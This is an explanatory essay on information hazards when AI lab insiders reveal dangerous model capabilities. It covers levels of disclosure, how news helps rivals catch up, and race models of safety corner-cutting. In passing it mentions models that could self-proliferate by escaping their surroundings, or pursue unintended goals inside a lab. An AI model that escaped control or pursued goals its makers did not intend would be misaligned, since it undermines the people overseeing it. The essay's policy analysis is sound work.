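# Information hazards when insiders disclose dangerous AI capabilities

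## What is an information hazard, and what can an AI lab insider reveal?

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Under the usual definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Information Hazards* (2011), the information may cause harm directly or "enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes harmful lies and errors. A hazard can exist even if nobody ever misuses the information. Lewis, Millett and colleagues applied the idea to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), arguing that information is increasingly a bigger security concern there than physical materials.

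The same problem arises in AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A lab tests and uses a new model for weeks or months before releasing it. If the model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, a few people inside the lab learn of it first, and any of them can tell others.

### Bostrom's types of hazard

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genome of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a bomb. A harmless counterpart in AI is the answer key to a mathematics benchmark (a standard test for models). Anyone who has the key can train a model to get a perfect score that doesn't measure its mathematical ability.

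A general idea can be a hazard even if no files leak, because someone who hears it may be able to work out the rest. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. If a company selling a maths tutor had found that trick first and accidentally revealed it, a competitor could have copied it in an afternoon. Bostrom also classed merely showing that something is possible as an idea hazard, because it can make a successful copy more likely.

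Attention hazard is harm from pointing people to a danger they could already have found but had not noticed. Suppose a shop's terms have always included a ten per cent discount for anyone who asks its chatbot. Hardly anybody reads the terms until someone quotes them in a popular post. Many customers then claim the discount, which costs the shop a lot of money that week. Bostrom explained that an adversary has to search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, so publicly discussing the worst weaknesses shortens the search even when all of them were already in print.

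A template hazard comes from an example that others imitate, sometimes without noticing. If a famous lab numbers its models with a confusing mix of letters and decimals, a dozen start-ups might copy it. A signalling hazard arises when an act reveals something about the person or firm behind it. When a lab advertises for twenty speech engineers, its rivals can guess that a voice product is coming. In Bostrom's own example, serious scholars may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves. An employee thinking of raising an alarm about AI may hesitate for much the same reason.

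He also sorted hazards by their effects, and three of those categories fit AI labs closely. An enemy hazard is the risk that an adversary grows stronger by learning something. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a rival gains ground, even if no one means harm. A knowing-too-much hazard falls on the person who holds the information, who can become a target for having it.

Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not try to measure how common or serious the harms are. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harms. Calling a fact an information hazard therefore does not settle whether anyone should keep quiet about it.

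### What insiders know, and why they know it first

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause or enable large-scale harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of nine, including cyber-offence, manipulation, help with acquiring weapons, building other AI systems, and "self-proliferation", the ability of a model to escape its surroundings and keep copies of itself running. Extreme harm in the paper means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As a rule of thumb, the paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

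The current lists look similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), produced by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. It also warns that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what a model might do. An insider can therefore have good evidence that a capability exists, but seldom good evidence that it does not. Often the insider has a test result and a judgement about what it means outside the laboratory, and two honest colleagues may judge it differently.

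An insider here means a current or former employee, contractor or outside tester with non-public knowledge of a lab's systems. Outside testers are included because some have extensive access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for example, gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public facts about how they used and monitored them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies kept some control over which of those facts METR could publish.

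Insiders learn what a model can do before the public does because labs develop and use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). More recent models, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also appear to have been used internally before release. This gap matters more as labs use their best models for AI research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that this internal work faces limited outside oversight. They noted that Anthropic stress-tested its Claude Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before opening it to wide internal use. For that day, at least, few people can have known what the model could do.

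In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two labs had already told the US government, and they withheld the methods from the public.

A model can also be dangerous before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) pointed out that thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and it can pursue unintended goals inside the lab. METR concluded that the public deserves to know how a lab is handling such risks, but added that responsible disclosure does not require announcing a capability immediately.

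### Five levels of detail

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Pell tests models before release at an AI lab called Wexcombe. Her team finds that an unreleased model can take control of a type of equipment that many power stations use, which no public model can do. Wexcombe's managers want another month of tests before they tell anyone outside the lab, but Pell thinks that is too long.

What she could reveal runs from almost nothing to everything:

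| Level | What the recipient learns | In Pell's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something worrying happened | "Our new model did something in testing that alarmed us." |
| 2 | Which capability | "It can take control of power-station equipment." |
| 3 | Which general approach | The broad kind of training or tools behind the result |
| 4 | The working method | The full procedure, in enough detail to repeat it |
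| 5 | The weights or code | The files themselves |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the lab's permission.

Levels 1 and 2 are existence disclosure, which reveals that Wexcombe has reached a capability but not how. Method disclosure begins at level 3 and covers how the lab reached the capability or how someone could use it. Writers on AI policy have made much the same distinction. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, listed openness about capabilities separately from openness about science, data and source code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a practical reason for the distinction: a company or country may find it in its own interest to tell others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but techniques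 for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share.

Disclosing only that a dangerous capability exists can still be hazardous. Shevlane and colleagues counted test results as potentially hazardous, alongside test datasets, techniques for eliciting a capability, and trained models. For reports between competing labs, they suggested that a lab say only when a model had crossed certain danger thresholds, set high enough to reveal little, and withhold the rest until release.

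The steps up the table do not all add the same amount of danger. Lewis and colleagues compared a harmful project to a puzzle and argued that the most hazardous piece is the hardest one to find. If the hard part of Wexcombe's result was thinking of the approach, a single sentence at level 3 could give away most of it. If the approach is obvious to any specialist and the difficulty lies in months of painstaking work, level 3 gives away little and level 4 gives away a lot. Pell may not know which is true. Level 1, by contrast, reveals too little, since an equipment maker can do very little with the news that something alarming happened somewhere.

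### Who hears it

The other choice is whom to tell. The narrowest audience is a colleague on Pell's team, followed by Wexcombe's managers and board. Outside the lab, the audience can widen to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements, then regulators and security agencies, then the companies that could repair whatever the model can attack, and then rival labs. The widest audience is the whole public, including attackers. A restricted disclosure goes only to chosen recipients, whereas anyone can read a public warning. Journalists are hard to place because each is a single recipient whose job is to publish.

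People disclosing hazardous information can decide how much detail to share separately from whom to share it with. Nonlinear, an organisation that starts projects on long-term risks, lists sharing part of the information and sharing it with some of the people as separate options in a digest of writing on information hazards. Charnock and colleagues proposed that labs vary both in their own reports, giving high-level summaries to the public and fuller accounts to regulators and trusted third parties. Some details would reach the public after a short delay.

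The audience matters because the danger of a fact depends on who can use it. Lewis and colleagues observed that only something like a state could use even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons, while one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. Pell's choice of recipient also affects which legal protections cover her. Restricting a disclosure works only as long as every recipient keeps it secret.

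Pell could write to an outside evaluator that already tests Wexcombe's models in confidence, and attach the full test procedure so that the evaluator can repeat it. This would give level 4 detail to a handful of readers. She could post online that Wexcombe has an unreleased model that alarmed its testers, and that managers have told nobody outside the lab. Anyone could read the post, but it would contain only level 1 detail. Or she could name the capability in a newspaper interview and, when the reporter doubts her, add a sentence about the kind of training that produced it. This would give level 3 detail to the public.

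The letter to the evaluator contains far more hazardous material than the interview, but it may well be safer if the evaluator's security is good. The interview shows how a disclosure can become more detailed than intended. Pell revealed the approach because she wanted the reporter to believe her. She can add detail later but cannot take it back. Several colleagues know what she knows, and any of them could give the same interview. This creates a risk of the unilateralist's curse, in which a group takes a step too often because its most optimistic member can take it alone.

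### The trade-off

The same warning can do both good and harm. If the equipment maker learns what Wexcombe's model can do, its engineers can look for the flaw, power companies can prepare to run stations by hand, and a regulator can ask how well Wexcombe guards the model. Ordinary people can adjust too. METR gave the example of photorealistic image generators, which mislead people less once the public knows what they can do. But a rival lab that reads the warning may decide it is falling behind and, as Shevlane and colleagues feared, rush its own release and spend less time on safety. An attacker who reads it learns where to look. Silence also carries risks. Lewis and colleagues argued that secrecy leaves well-meaning people open to accidents and makes defenders slower to respond, and Bostrom noted that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is worth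 having.

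## Does learning that a capability exists help rivals reach it?

A lab that hears of a rival's breakthrough learns that someone can reach the goal. How much that helps depends on what was holding the lab back. If its researchers had thought the goal was hopeless, they may now start working on it. If they were already working on it, the news alone helps them little, though learning how the rival did it could help them a lot.

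### A search under uncertainty

Pursuing a capability is worthwhile for a lab if the probability of success times the value of success exceeds the expected cost.

Suppose Wexcombe, whose unreleased model can take control of power-station equipment, has a rival called Tarn. Tarn could sell the same capability to power companies that want their defences tested, and it values that business at $400 million. Its researchers can think of ten approaches, each of which takes a month and costs $20 million to try. They put the chance that the capability is within Tarn's reach at 30 per cent. If it is, exactly one of the ten approaches will work.

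If the capability is within reach, Tarn will try five and a half approaches on average, including the one that works, and spend $110 million. If it isn't, Tarn will spend $200 million trying all ten and gain nothing. The expected cost is 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 200, or $173 million. The expected payoff is 0.3 × 400, or $120 million, so Tarn doesn't pursue the capability.

Then Ruth Pell, the Wexcombe tester, says publicly that the model exists. Tarn's researchers raise their estimate to 90 per cent. They aren't certain because Wexcombe may have chips or data that Tarn lacks. If Pell also lets slip the broad approach, Tarn can rule out eight of its ten candidates. If she reveals the full method, Tarn no longer needs to search.

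| What Tarn knows | Chance it is within reach | Approaches to try | Expected cost | Expected profit | Average time, if within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 10 | $173m | −$53m | Tarn does not start |
| The capability exists | 90% | 10 | $119m | $241m | 5.5 months |
| The broad approach | 90% | 2 | $31m | $329m | 1.5 months |
| The full method | 90% | 1 | $20m | $340m | 1 month |

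In this example, learning only that the capability exists gets Tarn to start, and the hint saves it four months. The full method saves only another two weeks, but that result depends on my assumption that each approach takes a month. If making the right approach work took a year of trial and error, the full method would save far more time than the hint.

The news also matters only to rivals who had doubted that the capability could be reached. Tarn breaks even when it puts the chance at about 41 per cent, so if its researchers had started at 80 per cent, they would already have been searching and would have learned almost nothing from Pell's announcement. An existence disclosure therefore speeds up rivals most when experts had thought the capability far off, and least when it is the next step in a widely watched trend. News of a rival's success can also change the payoff by making a lab afraid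 of falling behind, an effect studied in race models.

### Why followers arrive quickly

When a second lab matches the first within months, the announcement may have helped by showing that the capability was possible, or it may have had little effect. The second lab may have copied the first by reading published methods, stealing files, or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It may also have made the discovery independently. The best clues are when the second lab started and what it used. Often more than one explanation applies. The Soviet bomb project, for example, had spies' reports as well as the news of Hiroshima.

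Pell's warning would not directly help anyone copy the model. Wexcombe has not released it, so rivals cannot collect the outputs they would need to distil it. However, the warning might help a thief decide which lab to steal from.

GPT-3 is an early case. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 but withheld the weights. Huawei announced a Chinese model of similar size eleven months later, and Meta gave researchers a deliberate replica in May 2022. According to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how such models spread suggests that GPT-3's release sped up the process by creating publicity, revealing algorithmic insights and encouraging open-source tools. Rivals learned from the publicity that such a model was possible and worth building, and the insights and tools helped them copy it. Because OpenAI published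 the news and much of the method together, we can't tell from this case how fast rivals would have moved on the news alone. Meta's replica took two years to appear even though much of the method was public. A follower still needed expensive chips and engineers who could keep a huge training run going.

The gap was much shorter for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released an early version of its first one, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that scores rose with more of this training and more time to think. It kept the details secret and hid the raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, with the weights and a paper on the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight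 Models?*, put R1 130 days behind the leading public models at its release, which is the time between those two dates.

OpenAI's announcement, a level 3 disclosure among Pell's choices, had given rivals a hint as well as proof. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Kimi K3*, described R1 as the work of a lab that was extremely quick to pivot to reasoning models, which fits a lab reacting to news. But DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, so some of the groundwork was its own. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of copying, telling the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation. DeepSeek later denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs. R1 is good evidence that a hint helps a rival who is already prepared, but much weaker evidence about the effect of bare news.

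The Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Interconnects attributed the model to scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments. Everyone in the field already knew that better models were possible, so Moonshot can hardly have needed proof of that.

The clearest case of independent discovery comes from mathematics. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This logic problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* steps, and the hypothesis held that even the best algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. An internal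 Claude model discovered the result.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October 2026, but Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dated the core discovery by Anthropic's model to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published anything. Rumours can travel between labs, but Anthropic had no public announcement to follow. More likely, both labs had recently built models strong enough for the problem and tried them on it.

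Events after publication support a different explanation. A simpler, elementary refutation existed by late November (Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, but the simpler refutation took only about a month once the answer and a working method were public. That speed shows that disclosing the method helped, though knowing which way the answer went may have helped too. An AI capability would spread more slowly, because a rival lab has to train a model, whereas reworking a proof takes only pencil and paper.

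### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure of how long a capability stays with the leading labs. Many of the best are Chinese. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first public closed model that had matched its score. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison using its own index of many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How far behind are open models?* used narrower evidence, and the latter separated public benchmarks from private ones.

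| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
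| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

An older estimate from Epoch AI put the average lag at three months. The range of estimates matters more than any single figure. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer lag on private benchmarks may be closer to the truth. The lag on cyber skills, which are Pell's concern, is also longer than the general average.

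A few months is a sizeable gap at the current pace of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little less than half as long.

All these estimates count from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic had done so by September 2026, when it had an internal model that scored 181.8 on the company's own capability index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026). Fable 5.2, its strongest public model in December, scored 179.4.

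The lags also don't measure how much a warning would speed up rivals, because each lag follows a release, which lets rivals study and use the model as well as learn that it exists. Nobody has a comparison group of capabilities that stayed secret.

### Are methods now the more valuable secret?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses, which measure how well its models predict text before later training teaches them to act as assistants. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's own loss curve, including three unreleased models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This was an existence disclosure by a lab. Rivals could see that Anthropic had something stronger than its public models, and roughly how much stronger, but not how Anthropic had made it.

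Kaplan also revealed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He argued that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. A lab might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run.

Many companies and most governments could afford such a run. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A newcomer would lack the technique. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The improvement came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

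This reverses the position in 2020, when OpenAI had published much of GPT-3's method and the chips were the main obstacle. It also makes disclosing methods more dangerous. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried about plans to publish algorithmic advances and prevent their misuse by monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need less computing power than people thought, people could use those advances on smaller, unmonitored clusters. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest. He estimated that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, matching it with the newest methods would still take about 10^26.

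Computing power still matters. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments and for generating training data. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that went to serving customers, but the total is still far more than the cost of a $140 million training run. Finding a technique can cost far more than using it, so a leak can spare a rival an expensive search. A group that cannot afford a training run would gain more from the model's weights than from the technique.

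IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the company's training figures would help competitors, but judged the matter so important for regulation that it should not be kept secret.

### What a few months of lead are worth

How much a leak matters depends on what defenders would do in the months before rivals reached the capability on their own. Some people argue that leaks hardly matter because that time is so short.

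Suppose engineers need five months to repair the power-station equipment that Wexcombe's model can attack, and they work through the stations at a steady rate. Once attackers have the capability, they do an expected $200 million of damage a month if no station is repaired, and proportionately less as the repairs go on. If the engineers start only when the attacks do, half the stations are vulnerable on average over the five months, and the expected damage is 0.5 × 5 × 200, or $500 million. Every month of repairs before the attackers arrive reduces it:

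| Months of repairs before attackers have the capability | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| 0 | $500m |
| 1 | $320m |
| 2 | $180m |
| 3 | $80m |
| 4 | $20m |
| 5 or more | $0 |

If the lead is four months, Epoch AI's average, and the engineers start at once, a leak that then cuts the lead to two months raises the expected damage from $20 million to $180 million. If nobody tells the engineers, the damage is $500 million either way, and the leak only brings it forward by two months. So the reply that attackers would have got there soon anyway is roughly right when no one is using the lead, but badly wrong when defenders are.

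A warning can therefore be worth giving even if it speeds up attackers. A public warning that halved the four-month lead but got the engineers working on repairs would cut the expected damage from $500 million to $180 million. Telling only the engineers would reduce the damage further, provided they kept the secret. If the lead were six months, near Barry's estimate for cyber skills, a leak that shortened it by one month would do no damage, because the repairs would still finish in time.

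This calculation leaves out some complications. A rival lab that catches up isn't necessarily an attacker, and may guard its model well. The danger spreads much further if someone releases or steals the weights. Some dangers have no quick fix, so extra months help defenders less. The lead also renews itself because, as Interconnects observed, the best closed models keep unlocking new tasks while open models catch up on old ones. Each new dangerous capability gives defenders another few months, starting while the model is still inside the lab if someone tells them about it.

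## Does knowing who is ahead make an AI race more dangerous?

A warning can change how carefully a rival works as well as how soon it catches up. Tarn may skip some safety tests to close the gap with Wexcombe, and Wexcombe may skip some to stay ahead. How likely this is depends on how far apart the two labs are and how much a small lead is worth.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*,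 whatever precautions the losers took.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. When µ is large, the gaps between teams tend to be too wide for a trailing team to catch up by dropping its precautions.

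In equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do, and that level depends on what the teams know. The table gives the winner's safety level when there are two teams, where *x* is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead. Safety never goes above 1. The last two columns apply the paper's formulas to two sample settings.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Average risk of disaster (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | Average risk of disaster (µ = 1, *e* = 0.5) |
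|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / 2*e* | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | *x* / (1 + *e*) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | Δ / *e* | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, has an even chance of winning, and in these two settings cutting safety would improve its odds too little to justify the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is, because a strong team will probably win without cutting safety.

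When all capabilities are public, only the size of the lead, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the laggard must lower its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ / *e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ / *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes the race more dangerous, and called this an information hazard. In their model, teams are always safest when they know nothing. But real labs know roughly what their own models can do, so an insider's warning moves them from private knowledge (the second row) towards public knowledge (the third). That can make the race safer or more dangerous, as the two settings show. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge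 when µ and enmity are both low.

Suppose µ = 2, *e* = 1 and Wexcombe's capability is 1.2. While each lab knows only its own capability, Wexcombe chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins, with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. It does so whether Tarn is just behind or far behind, because it can't tell which. Once both capabilities are public, the size of the lead makes a large difference:

| Tarn's capability | Wexcombe's lead | Risk before | Risk after |
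|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 40% | 10% |

Here publicity makes the race safer if Tarn is less than half as capable as Wexcombe, and more dangerous if the gap is smaller.

### When a small lead settles the race

In that model the slightest lead wins for certain, so a close rival is a serious threat. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the journal version of a working paper called *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They modelled two states and gave the weaker one some chance of winning through luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

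1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. A race is likely to be decisive when the technology improves on something that already works, and indecisive when researchers are still searching for an approach.

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up and the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. States that learn they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. In an indecisive race, the first effect is stronger because cutting precautions adds little to a state's chance of winning. In a decisive race between bitter rivals, the second effect can be stronger. In the paper's main simulation, with µ at 1.44 and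 enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below.

Making teams' capabilities public doesn't always add much risk, even in a decisive race. *Racing to the Precipice* models an infinitely decisive race, and with the same µ and enmity, its formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent whether or not teams know each other's capabilities.

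Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the two effects with cases from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, it became public that the space race was close. The United States, which had given its own programme low priority, hurried and launched a satellite four months later. The missile race of the same years began when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster instead of giving up. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

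These cases are illustrations chosen to fit the model, and the missile race fits only in part. Khrushchev's claim was false and nobody could check it, so the lead was never really public. But the United States kept building missiles well after it learned that it was far ahead, and had built more than 1,000 by 1965.

### Far ahead or barely ahead

Ruth Pell's public warning could make the race safer if Wexcombe is far ahead. Tarn would see that it can't win by skipping tests, and Wexcombe would have time for the extra month of testing that its managers want. If Wexcombe is barely ahead, the warning could lead both labs to drop tests. The harm would be greatest if the capability is a refinement of known methods and power companies will buy from whichever lab finishes first.

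Pell probably can't tell which situation she is in. She knows what Wexcombe's model can do, but not how capable Tarn's unreleased models are. Tarn knows its own position, so it could work out the gap from her warning. Wexcombe would learn only that Tarn now knows more, and it might assume the worst. Neither model of the race covers this one-sided disclosure. Since followers have often caught up within months, Pell would be unwise to assume the lead is large.

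Her warning could also change the number of competitors and the decisiveness of the race, which both models hold fixed. The news might bring Tarn into a race that Wexcombe had been running alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues argued that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists grew surer that a bomb would work, and that the United States then took more risks. Proof that a capability exists could have a similar effect on AI labs.

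In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. They found that a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The laggard's carelessness also matters if its own tests can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made safety depend on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, the risk rose, because each side bore the burden of its own precautions but got only part of the benefit.

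### Labs that can slow down

In both race models, each side has a fixed capability and makes a single choice of safety level. The models include no regulator, no public that might object, and no way for rivals to agree to slow down. Economists relaxed several of these assumptions in 2026 and found results more favorable to openness.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. Suppose a month of racing raises a firm's own profits by 2 per cent and lowers its rival's by 1 per cent, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Suppose also that firms discount future profits by 3 per cent a month, and that the monthly chance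 of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If that chance is below 0.5 per cent, the firms won't keep to a safe pace. If it is above 1 per cent, keeping to a safe pace is always a stable outcome. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

In that middle range, secrecy can end mutual restraint, because a firm that hides its internal progress can speed up and build a lead before its rival notices. With the numbers above and a 0.6 per cent monthly chance of disaster, the paper's formulas show that restraint can survive if progress stays hidden for no more than about nine months. At 0.55 per cent, the limit is about four months. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, which falls between those limits. The result supports regular reporting, for instance by an outside evaluator based in the lab. A single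 leak by an insider doesn't give rivals the same assurance, because they can't expect to hear about the next secret advance.

Even here, more openness can do harm. In an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing its technology can't restart. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both firms may race until there is a disaster. But when each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each waits to see the other stop first.

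Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs over the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Labs that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate the incentives rather than measure the real danger. If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without the rule, since none could get ahead. That would be method disclosure on a huge scale, and Gan noted that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

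### When a warning leads to regulation

A regulator can change the result even if the labs are as hostile as before. In the example where Wexcombe leads by 0.1, Pell's warning raised the risk from 40 to 90 per cent. Suppose the warning also leads to a rule that no lab may go below a safety level of 0.7. Tarn can no longer overtake by dropping all its precautions, so Wexcombe can use its whole lead for extra safety, choose a level of 0.8 and still win. The risk falls to 20 per cent, half what it was before the warning.

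If the only possible outcomes are a 0.7 minimum or no rule, the warning lowers the expected risk only when the chance of getting the rule in time is above about 70 per cent. But when Wexcombe is far ahead, the warning helps even without a rule.

The effect of the minimum also depends on which labs it binds. If it binds Wexcombe but not Tarn, Tarn can win with a safety level just below 0.6. The risk is then about 40 per cent, the same as before the warning, but the less careful lab wins. Gan likewise found that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that American rules would also slow Chinese labs, because the American models they could distil would be less capable and the algorithms they could steal would be less advanced.

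Public reaction could penalise developers that neglect safety, as a regulator might. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a developer that ignores safety may be found out, and then nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. A warning that described skipped tests as well as a new capability would make that penalty more likely. Many people are ready to listen to such a warning. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, quoted by josefely in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

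Some people inside the labs also support slowing down. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing laws that would include a speed limit and evaluators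 with employee-like access.

Officials who hear a warning may also decide to race harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Pell's warning is more likely to produce a safety rule if officials see the model as a danger to their own power stations than if they see it as a weapon another country might build first.

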